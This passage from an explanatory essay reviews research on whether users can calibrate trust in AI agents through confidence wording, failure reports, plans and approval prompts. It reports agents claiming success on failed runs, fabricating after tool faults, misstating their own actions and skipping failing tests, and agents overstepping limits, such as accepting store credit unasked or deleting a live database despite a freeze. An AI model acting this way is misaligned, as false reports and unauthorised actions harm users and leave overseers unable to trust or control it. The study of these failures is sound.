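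The last 30 rounds give better evidence of harm. Confident answers in those rounds were always right and hesitant ones always wrong, but this group still chose well only 86% of the time, compared with an average of 97% for the group whose AI had used accurate wording throughout. They must have rejected confident answers that were right, relied on hesitant ones that were wrong, or both. Five early errors had apparently made all of the AI's wording less useful to them. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which could have hidden some of the harm.

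### The same words, read differently

Users can also interpret the same phrase differently depending on its context. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared reliance on identical wording in different contexts, with 50 new participants in each experiment. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" when it came from a system that usually sounded certain than from one that usually sounded unsure. They also relied more on answers to questions that involved calculation. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by under two percentage points on average, even though they are no evidence that the answer is right.

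How much users rely on confident answers also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested three models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. About 15% of the strongly confident answers from GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, were wrong. For each of French, German and Japanese, the researchers then recruited 45 people who spoke both that language and English, and showed them only the openings of answers. On average, participants relied on confident openings 65% of the time. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 79%, and lowest in French, at 55%.

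GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same participants were more likely to rely on a hesitant opening in Japanese than on one in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the reliance rate for confident wording by the share of confident answers that were wrong, and got a risk per confident answer of 11.7% for GPT-4o in Japanese and 7.5% in English. If a model gives fewer confident answers in Japanese, its users may not meet more errors of this kind overall. The calculation also combines reliance measured on trivia questions with error rates from a different set of test questions, so it is only a rough estimate.

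A model may also have useful information about its own accuracy that its explanations don't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in three models' answers with the models' own confidence. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers selected explanations to match the model's confidence in each answer, though some of the calibration gap remained for most models.

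This is one of the few results in which a change of wording improved discrimination as well as calibration. But the researchers applied their selection rule to results they had already collected, so they didn't test it in a working system. Matching an agent's words to its confidence also won't help users tell the claims it will win from those it will lose if the agent is equally sure of both.

### The cost of expressing more doubt

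If users take plain statements as certain, one remedy is for agents to express doubt more often. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being asked and use plain statements only when they are confident. Their experiments also show that unnecessary hedging can hurt users' results at first. A third group of 25 participants saw an AI that hedged on five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. They averaged 66% in those rounds, compared with 76% for the group with the overconfident AI, because they passed up correct answers. Unlike that group, they recovered fully, averaging 98% in the last 30 rounds.

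Those participants learned the right answer after every round. In ordinary use, without that feedback, the underreliance could last much longer.

The amount of useful help lost depends on the agent's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence signals for factual questions typically have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model has to discard more than half of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, it would keep fewer than 38 right answers and about two wrong ones.

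The refund agent in the table at the start of this section has the same problem. Suppose a user delegates a claim only when the agent's stated confidence is above 70%. At first, the user delegates the 50 claims marked 90%, and 17 of them fail. After the developer relabels the groups as 66%, 60% and 45%, the user delegates nothing. This is correct by the user's own standard, but the agent is now useless to them, even though it would have succeeded on 60 claims. If the agent instead stated 90% for full-price items and 30% for sale items, the user could delegate only the full-price claims, as Ben could, and would miss only the 15 sale-item claims that would have succeeded.

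## What do error messages and failure reports teach users?

An agent's stated confidence gives a user some idea of how likely a refund claim is to fail. A user who receives an accurate failure report learns that a particular claim did fail, and perhaps why, which should be a better guide to what to delegate next.

The evidence on whether agents report failures comes from agents that take actions, mostly in test environments. Some of the evidence on how people respond comes from users of real agents, and the rest comes from studies of chatbots and forecasting algorithms that only gave advice.

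### From a tool's error to the user's screen

Suppose a user asks an agent to recover $60 for an order. The agent leaves a digit out of the order number, and the refund tool returns this invented result:

```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "E-4107: order_id must have 9 digits" }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguishes protocol errors, where the request has the wrong structure, from tool execution errors, which carry the `isError` flag. Execution errors include invalid inputs, faults in an outside service and refusals under business rules. An accepted proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, put invalid inputs in this group so that models could correct them without human help. If an agent can fix an input and try again, for example by adding a missing digit, the user has little reason to hear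 about the error.

The second call returns "Claim rejected: return window closed", also marked as an error. The agent looks for a workaround and finds another tool that requests goodwill credit. It accepts $20 in store credit, which permanently closes the claim. The user wanted $60 in cash, but because this last call succeeds, the most recent result the model reads contains no error. The table shows four messages the agent might then send.

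| Type of report | Message | What the user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | "Error E-4107." | Something failed, but the code refers to the typing mistake the agent has already fixed |
| Vague apology | "Sorry, I ran into a problem with your refund." | The task failed in some way, but perhaps nothing has changed |
| Specific report | "The shop refused a cash refund because the return window had closed. I accepted $20 in store credit, which closed the claim. You have not recovered the other $40." | What failed, what the agent changed and what remains undone |
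| False success | "Your refund is sorted." | That the agent can handle late returns, which is wrong |

Only the specific report helps the user distinguish late returns from other claims. It also shows that the agent accepted store credit without asking, so the user can better predict whether it will stay within its authorisation next time. The vague apology would also lower the user's expectations, but probably for every kind of claim.

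Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether it succeeded, and to report accurately it has to say so. If a shop's website stops responding after the agent submits a claim form, the claim may or may not have gone through. A user who is told that the claim failed might file a second one, while a user who is told that it was filed might wait for money that never comes. The agent would do better to say that it submitted the form but received no confirmation.

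### How failures go missing

Agents notice a failure much more often when the tool returns an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without faults, only 32 points below their detection rate for wrong values. A prompt asking for a check after every call did not close the gap between reported errors and wrong values.

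An agent can't report a fault it hasn't noticed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, usually because the agent accepted bad data the first time it saw them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar rate, 10–25% depending on the prompt, for agents that asserted a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding a single prompt sentence naming a failure state cut the rate about tenfold.

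That is a simple fix, but it only helps with failures a tool can detect. For example, a refund form can go through without error for the wrong order. *RUIBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots, which can likewise carry out each movement and still not complete the task. Even when told which actions had failed, the agents ended 81.2% of failed attempts by claiming completion, compared with 87.5% without that information. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also describes unsupported claims of success after a visible tool error.

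Several benchmarks measure how often this happens. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers customer-service and personal-app tasks, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers work in a computer terminal, and *CodeActionBench* (2026) covers robots, as *RUIBench* does.

| Source | Task | Failed runs that ended with a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Customer service, where only the agent has control | 44–52% |
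| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Customer service, where a simulated user can also check | 3% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Personal apps, for agents that announce completion | 75.8% |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | Terminal work | 78% (35 of 45) |
| *RUIBench* | Robot control, two agents | 71% and 82% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Robot manipulation, three set-ups | 15%, 27% and 34% |

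The rates vary too much to support a general figure for how often agents hide failures. The agents in *CodeActionBench* had a field for reporting whether they had succeeded, which may have encouraged honesty, but in some attempts they ran out of budget before they could report anything. The rate was low where a simulated user could check, which suggests that checking helps. However, this result comes from a single type of customer service, and according to the paper, more such tests are needed before the check can be treated as the cause.

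The wording of these reports gives users little warning. In all 35 final reports in *Finding the Right Fit*, the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy while checking its work but blamed it on something else, such as a fault in its own test.

The evidence of failure was often available to the agent. *RUIBench* gave a fresh model only the final images each agent had already received, and the model recognised 70% of one agent's false claims and 81% of the other's. Language models that judged whole runs in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* did worse, because they took confident closing messages as evidence of completion. People may make the same mistake, which is a reason to check the bank account before reading an agent's report about a refund.

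### What users say goes wrong

These benchmarks don't show which failures people notice, or what they do about them. Mittal and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Microsoft Research, studied this in two stages. They first collected 163,487 posts, published between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and coding tools. With help from a language model, they used the posts to develop MANDATE, a list of 23 kinds of delegation failure. They then used GPT-5.1 to label the whole collection, which identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

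| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundary | 15.7% | It takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than the evidence allows |
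| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals one customer's details to another |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It skips a failing test to make the results look good |

False accounts of the agent's own actions were the most common kind of misrepresentation, at 10.3% of all reported failures. One agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. Another 3.1% of failures were misstatements about the agent's tools. Some of these can cause underreliance, as when an agent with a Gmail connector told a user that it couldn't send email, which could lead the user to keep sending emails by hand.

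These figures are shares of the complaints people chose to post, so they don't show how often agents fail or lie. Someone who never discovers that an agent missed a file can't complain about it, so silent failures are probably underrepresented. GPT-5.1's labelling was also incomplete. In a check against human judgements of 95 posts, its labels were right about 95% of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures.

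In the second stage, 73 people who often delegated to agents each read scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure. They said whether they had experienced each one and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues found that failures rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (Spearman's ρ = −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Failing to ask before a risky step and misreporting an action were among the failures rated serious and hard to notice.

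This is a worrying combination, but the ratings concern written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. The scenario had just described the failure, so participants had to guess how easily they would have spotted it without being told. They may also have judged some failures severe because they seemed hard to notice. The correlation doesn't show that people most often miss the failures that do the most damage.

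People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. But people can only report the failures they noticed, so anyone who had missed one would have counted as not having experienced it.

Experienced users also thought the failures were less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to handle failures, or people with worse experiences may have stopped using agents and so weren't in the study.

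Memory is also a poor guide to where agents fail. Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure that fitted the definition when asked at the start to recall one. Together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds, although at least one participant recognised each kind after reading a scenario. The ranking of failures on Reddit was also almost uncorrelated with how many participants had experienced each one (ρ = 0.03). A user's impression of where an agent fails may therefore depend more on which failures are memorable than on which are common.

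Misrepresentation led participants to propose checking the agent's work themselves. One participant whose agent had overstepped its task said they now review the actual changes to files "rather than trusting the agent's summary". This is sensible when reports are unreliable, but it takes up some of the time that delegating was meant to save. The study measured experiences and intentions, and didn't test whether anyone could predict an agent's next failure.

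### A frozen screen and a detailed notice

Some failures produce no report. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants planned a holiday, made slides or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development, and described their thoughts as they worked.

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without giving an error message or advice. Many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing", and put this down to their own ignorance of the platform.

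What users learn from a failure depends on what they think caused it. A user who blames their own settings may waste time changing them, and has no reason to expect the agent to freeze on the next website. If they know instead that the site blocks automated visitors, they can predict that similar sites will too, and do those tasks by hand. Participants were often positive about the agents even when a task failed, so their praise is weak evidence that they understood what the agents could do. Shome and colleagues recorded these interpretations in interviews, but didn't test participants' predictions. The sessions were also short, and the researchers chose tasks they knew were feasible.

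The system in *ReUseIt*, by Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026), shows what a more specific report might look like. They had a web agent attempt a task several times, then used its failures to write checks and its successes to write recovery steps. On later runs, a language model looks at a screenshot before or after key actions and checks whether the page is in the expected state. If it isn't, the agent retries up to three times. If the retries fail, the user gets a notice that explains where and why the agent failed, which of its actions caused the problem, and how to help.

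Without such a notice, diagnosis is slow. In a preliminary study, six people each reviewed recordings of three tasks they knew had failed. They took about 15 minutes to find the problems, or five minutes a task, although the agent typically took less than three minutes to do a task. Even then, they weren't always sure of the cause.

Nine people then compared runs with and without the new checks. Seven rated the ReUseIt messages helpful for understanding the agent's actions and problems, and two were neutral. For an agent that followed a plan without these checks, five rated the messages positively and three negatively. Participants gave 9 pieces of guidance for the ReUseIt runs and 17 for each of the two alternatives.

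Liu and colleagues conclude that trust can collapse if an agent misreports its behaviour, but they base this only on comments from two participants. One complained that the agent often said it had succeeded when it hadn't, which made its message useless for working out the problem. Neither comment shows how far trust falls, or whether it falls to the right level.

The benefits of the notice are also hard to separate from those of a better agent. Across 15 benchmark tasks, the checks and recovery steps raised the success rate from 24% to 70%, so participants may have liked the messages partly because there were fewer failures to explain. They watched recordings instead of delegating their own tasks, and the study measured how helpful they found the messages. One participant said the checks made it possible to know where the agent would fail, a promising claim that the researchers didn't test.

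All of these tasks involved finding information, such as flights or house prices, so a failed run left little to undo. A report on a failed refund would also need to list what the agent had changed.

### Does a good apology help users predict the next error?

Users learn little from a vague apology about what went wrong, but they may still prefer some apologies to others. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a reservation time wrong, invented a research citation or suggested careers based on a gender stereotype. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave a cause, and an empathic one acknowledged the effect on the user. The same correction followed each apology.

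People preferred explanatory apologies overall. When the error was stereotyped career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and some felt that explaining the error by the training data shifted the blame. For the invented citation, they showed no clear preference after correction for multiple comparisons.

This last result shows why users' preferences aren't enough to judge whether their expectations are accurate. In the explanatory apology for the false citation, the chatbot said that it generates answers from patterns in its training data and doesn't verify them in real time. A user who understood this could predict that other citations might also be false. "I'm sorry" contains no such information, yet people didn't clearly favour the explanation. An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. If an agent blames its own mistake on a website fault, the user might like the explanation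 and expect the agent to succeed on the next website.

Participants in the experiment also rated whether they would trust the chatbot to be correct next time, and they were more willing to do so after the wrong reservation time than after either of the other mistakes. But this question compared types of error, not types of apology, and the chatbot in the scenarios had no real success rate against which to check participants' trust. Ashktorab and colleagues therefore measured which apologies people like, not which ones improve calibration or discrimination.

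### When seeing errors puts people off

An honest failure report shows the user that the agent makes mistakes, and people sometimes overreact to mistakes by machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

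As in delegation, participants chose a forecaster before seeing the forecasts. Some of their choices show that they lost too much confidence, because switching to a forecaster with a worse record is a mistake for anyone trying to earn more.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and describes earlier evidence as mixed. This preference is compatible with findings that people avoid algorithms if people start with high expectations of machines and lower them sharply after an error. Jones and colleagues' participants were initially more willing to follow language models than human advisers.

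Users' reactions to errors can discourage developers from making agents report failures. Suppose two refund agents both succeed on 80% of claims, but the first reports its failures and the second hides them. A user who reacts strongly to errors may drop the first and keep the second. Developers who judge their product by how many users stay would then have little reason to improve its failure reporting.

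Users may react less strongly to an error if they have some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A failure report that lets users correct the claim might therefore keep them from giving up, but it wouldn't by itself teach them which claims will fail.

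Deliberately showing people an AI's weaknesses doesn't necessarily help either. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right on eight reviews in each batch of ten. Between two batches, most participants did a debugging exercise on eight more reviews. They judged whether the AI's advice was right, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then saw the correct answers. The researchers expected the exercise to improve people's estimates of the AI and their decisions about when to follow it.

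| Measure, for those who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Neither expectation held. People relied on the AI less, rejecting more of its good advice, but were no better at resisting its bad advice. Before the exercise, they had underestimated the AI, guessing that it got about six answers in ten right, and the exercise didn't correct this.

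The choice of examples may have contributed. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews, compared with a fifth of the others, so anyone who took the debugging reviews as typical would have had good reason to trust it less. A list of an agent's failed refund claims can also mislead users about how often it fails if the list leaves out the successful ones. A message such as "This is the second failure in 20 claims" would at least give the user a failure rate.

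It is less certain that the exercise caused the fall in reliance. He and colleagues also had a control group that worked through the same eight reviews without feedback. The changes did not differ significantly across the groups, so some of the fall may have come from fatigue or from differences between the two batches. Average estimates of the AI's accuracy barely moved in two of the three debugging groups. The safest conclusion is that the exercise didn't help, and there are some signs that it made underreliance worse.

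He and colleagues compared people's estimates of the AI's accuracy with its real accuracy, which the studies of apologies, ReUseIt and commercial agents did not do. But the researchers asked about the ten reviews people had just finished, which isn't quite the same as asking them to predict the next ten.

### When better reporting lets more failures through

Better reporting can also change how much users check. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of every 100 tasks and reports 15 of those failures (75%). The other 85 runs end without an error message, but five of them (5.9%) have failed. A user who checks a random half of those 85 runs, and recognises every failure they check, misses an average of 2.5 of the five unreported failures.

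Suppose the developer raises the reporting rate to 85%. Only three failures per 100 tasks now go unreported, and the user, impressed by the improvement, stops checking.

| Failures the agent reports | Runs without an error message that the user checks | Silent failures per 100 tasks | Uncaught failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Half | 5 | 2.5 |
| 85% | None | 3 | 3 |
| 85% | Half | 3 | 1.5 |
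| 95% | None | 1 | 1 |

The agent now reports more of its failures, yet uncaught failures have risen from 2.5% to 3% of all tasks. If it reported 95% of its failures, uncaught failures would fall to 1% even if the user checked nothing. The break-even reporting rate is 87.5%, at which unreported failures would make up 2.5% of tasks, the same share that went uncaught before.

A run without an error message succeeds 94.1% of the time at the lower reporting rate and 96.4% of the time at the 85% rate, so the user is right to trust such a run more at the higher rate. More failures then get through because the user checks less, even though their expectations could be perfectly calibrated at both rates.

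Whether it is a mistake to stop checking quiet runs depends on how much time the user loses to each uncaught failure. Suppose a check takes two minutes and an uncaught failure takes 45. Checks and failures together originally took about 198 minutes per 100 tasks. After the improvement, they take 151 minutes if the user keeps checking half of the quiet runs, and 135 if the user stops. Stopping is the better choice, although more failures get through than before. If each uncaught failure takes five hours instead, the totals are 835 minutes originally, 533 with continued checks and 900 without, so it is better to keep checking.

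The numbers are invented, and none of the human studies above measured whether users check less when an agent reports more of its failures. The calculation also assumes the user knows the reporting rate. Users can't learn this rate from error messages alone, because those cover only the failures the agent reported. A user who stops checking altogether would also have no early warning if an update made the agent's reports less honest again.

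## Do plans and approval prompts help users stop wrong actions?

A failure report comes after the agent has acted, but the user has to recognise a wrong action beforehand to stop it. An agent's interface can let the user review and approve a plan before work starts, which delegates the whole task, or approve single actions as the agent proposes them, which delegates one step at a time.

The evidence below comes from an experiment with a simulated agent, one company's data on people using its coding agent, and a collection of real incidents.

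### What plans and prompts leave out

In the earlier refund claim, which ended in $20 of store credit, the agent's plan might have been to find the order, check the returns policy and request a refund. A user who read this plan could have objected to the approach before the agent acted. But the plan could not have included the shop's refusal or the store credit, because the agent had no information about either yet.

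An approval prompt for the store credit might show the tool's name, the order number and "$20", so the user could spot a wrong order or amount. But unless the application adds more context, the prompt doesn't show that the shop has refused cash or that accepting credit closes the claim.

A plan and an approval prompt can both look right when the action is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a user who told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. A plan to "find the job and cancel it" would have matched the request. An approval prompt might have shown the job's identifier, but that would have helped only if the user remembered the identifier of their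 own job.

### A plausible plan that did half the job

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of review with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent worked in a simulation, so it moved no real money. Each participant did six tasks, which the researchers chose so that the agent's initial plan was flawed for three and correct for the other three.

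Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people. One group could only watch the agent plan and act. Another could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action, and the fourth could do both. Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the agent's execution of it, to produce a correct outcome.

He and colleagues counted someone's trust in a plan as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. This is closer to a test of whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. All four groups scored about 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting all six initial plans.

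The table covers the 63 people who could only watch. The trust figures follow from their calibration scores.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

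On average, these participants trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

The table also shows a problem with the calibration score. The researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as miscalibrated, although the result was usually correct, and trusting the trip plan counted as calibrated, although the trip usually went wrong. Even judged by results, people trusted the agent too much, since they trusted 87% of the plans and it succeeded on 54% of the tasks.

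The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead people. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan had two main steps, logging in and carrying out the transactions, and listed both transactions under the second step. The plan covered the whole request, but the agent took only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

A tutorial had explained the required plan format, and people who could edit the plan had a button that split a step in two. Even so, the result was correct for only 10% of those who could edit just the plan and 13% of those who could also correct actions. To see the flaw, users had to know how the agent would convert the text into actions, so reading the plan more closely wouldn't have been enough. People who noticed the missing sale during execution could no longer add a step to the plan.

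Approving individual actions helped more with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, being able to correct actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most still ended up with a wrong result.

Editing could also damage a good plan. On the alarm task, the success rate was 95% for people who could only watch and 75% for those who could edit the plan but not the actions. Across all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor editing the actions reliably improved results.

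Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did so at least once. Reviewing took more effort and made people less confident, but it didn't make their trust more accurate. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

More recent models may write better plans, and people may read more carefully when their own money is at risk. Participants could earn a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. All three flawed plans were for tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from that of a risky task.

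### Does approving almost everything mean people aren't reading?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company's March post on the same feature gave the approval rate for prompts as 93%. Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that people examine them more closely. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, so a rejection doesn't necessarily stop a wrong action.

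A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users aren't paying attention. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are harmful. A user who reads every prompt and rejects only those 10 approves 99%. A user who rejects 30 of the 1,000 prompts at random approves 97%, but stops only 0.3 of the harmful commands on average.

To measure whether users pay attention to permission prompts, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it caused no harm.

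Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is only slightly higher than the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users reject, though this comparison is rough because it involves different people.

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention after many prompts. The decline over a session fits this but could have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, which would help rule this out.

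Learning could also explain part of the decline. Suppose a user expects one command in ten to be dangerous, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten commands, one of them dangerous. After 50 harmless commands, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to one in 60, so the user has less reason to read each prompt carefully. They may be right about how rare dangerous commands are and still approve one when it appears. In that case their trust is well calibrated, but they discriminate poorly between dangerous and harmless commands.

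These tests come from the vendor, Anthropic, which used the results to argue that a product change was safe. The same announcement replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for many customers. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, a "clearly dangerous" command should be easier to recognise than an attempt to cancel the wrong job. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones.

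The exact 13.6% may therefore not apply to people working on their own projects. But 910 of 1,053 people approved a command chosen to be obviously dangerous, which is strong evidence that an approval prompt alone is an unreliable safeguard.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are not typical, and a language model graded the harm, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often approval fails in general.

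Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. In those sessions, the user has to notice a wrong action while the agent is working.

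Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who sets aside time to examine one important change may well do better than a tester answering their fiftieth prompt, but the experiment didn't test that kind of review.

### Better-placed trust or habit?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to see how much freedom people give agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, gives the main figures for Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.

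According to The Decoder, Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but those who have turned approval off have to interrupt it. Experienced users may therefore be watching the agent's work and stepping in when necessary. If they have learned when to step in, their trust is better placed.

But habit could produce the same figures. Users who are tired of prompts may turn them off and then interrupt more often only because they have no prompt to refuse. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

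The overall rates at which people turn off approval and interrupt the agent can't show whether their trust is better placed or a habit. We would need to know whether they turn off approval mainly for tasks the agent does well, and whether they interrupt mainly when it is about to make a mistake.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares delegation with results across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions, so most users were setting the agent's goals and leaving the individual steps to it.

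People who seemed expert in the task delegated more with each instruction, which led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, experts still succeeded by this standard 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

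So people who delegated more also got better results, as we would expect if their trust were well placed. But the ratings of both expertise and success came from language models applied to the session transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice. Experts may also have succeeded because they gave clearer instructions, without being any better at predicting the agent's mistakes.

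Knowing the subject is also different from having experience with agents. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people who reported more experience with automatic assistants judged the agent's results slightly less accurately (correlation −0.20). Experience may make people more comfortable with agents without teaching them when to intervene.

### Whether a user can know, see, stop and undo

Even an attentive user can stop a wrong action only if the system gives them the chance. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University examined how users lose that chance. They collected 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 kinds of failure, including agents exceeding what users had asked for, users being unable to see what an agent was doing, and users being unable to repair the damage.

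In 453 incidents, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the agent led the work, and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups, but in different forms. For example, people can often correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may have deleted the files needed to reverse its action.

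Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how someone deploys the agent as well as on the model. The table gives an example of each.

| What the user needed to do | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the agent would do | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen | Permission to search but not to buy |
| See what it was doing | Claude Cowork tidied a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared | A list of files before their removal |
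| Stop it | An OpenClaw agent deleted over 200 emails while its user sent stop commands from her phone | A stop button outside the conversation |
| Undo the result | Google's Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a project's cache | A backup the agent couldn't reach |

The incidents come from public reports, some of which contain unproven allegations. Like the Reddit complaints, these reports can't show how common each kind of failure is, and they may overrepresent severe failures. The suggestions in the last column are inferences from the incidents, and nobody has tested them by repeating the same task with different settings. Wang and colleagues propose tests of this kind, which would change only the deployment and keep the model and task the same.

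The taxonomy can't show whether reviewing plans works better than approving actions, because it groups users who approve a plan beforehand with users who see only a summary afterwards. Both count as high-autonomy, although only the users who approve a plan could have stopped the work.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the database behind a company founder's live system. The founder had put the agent under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it not to make any changes. Wang and colleagues use the case to show that a user can set a clear limit and still have no control over what happens.

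The founder knew that the agent was supposed to change nothing. Unlike "sort out my refund", this instruction left little room for interpretation. But the agent could still delete the database, so the limit on what it was allowed to do existed only in the founder's instructions.

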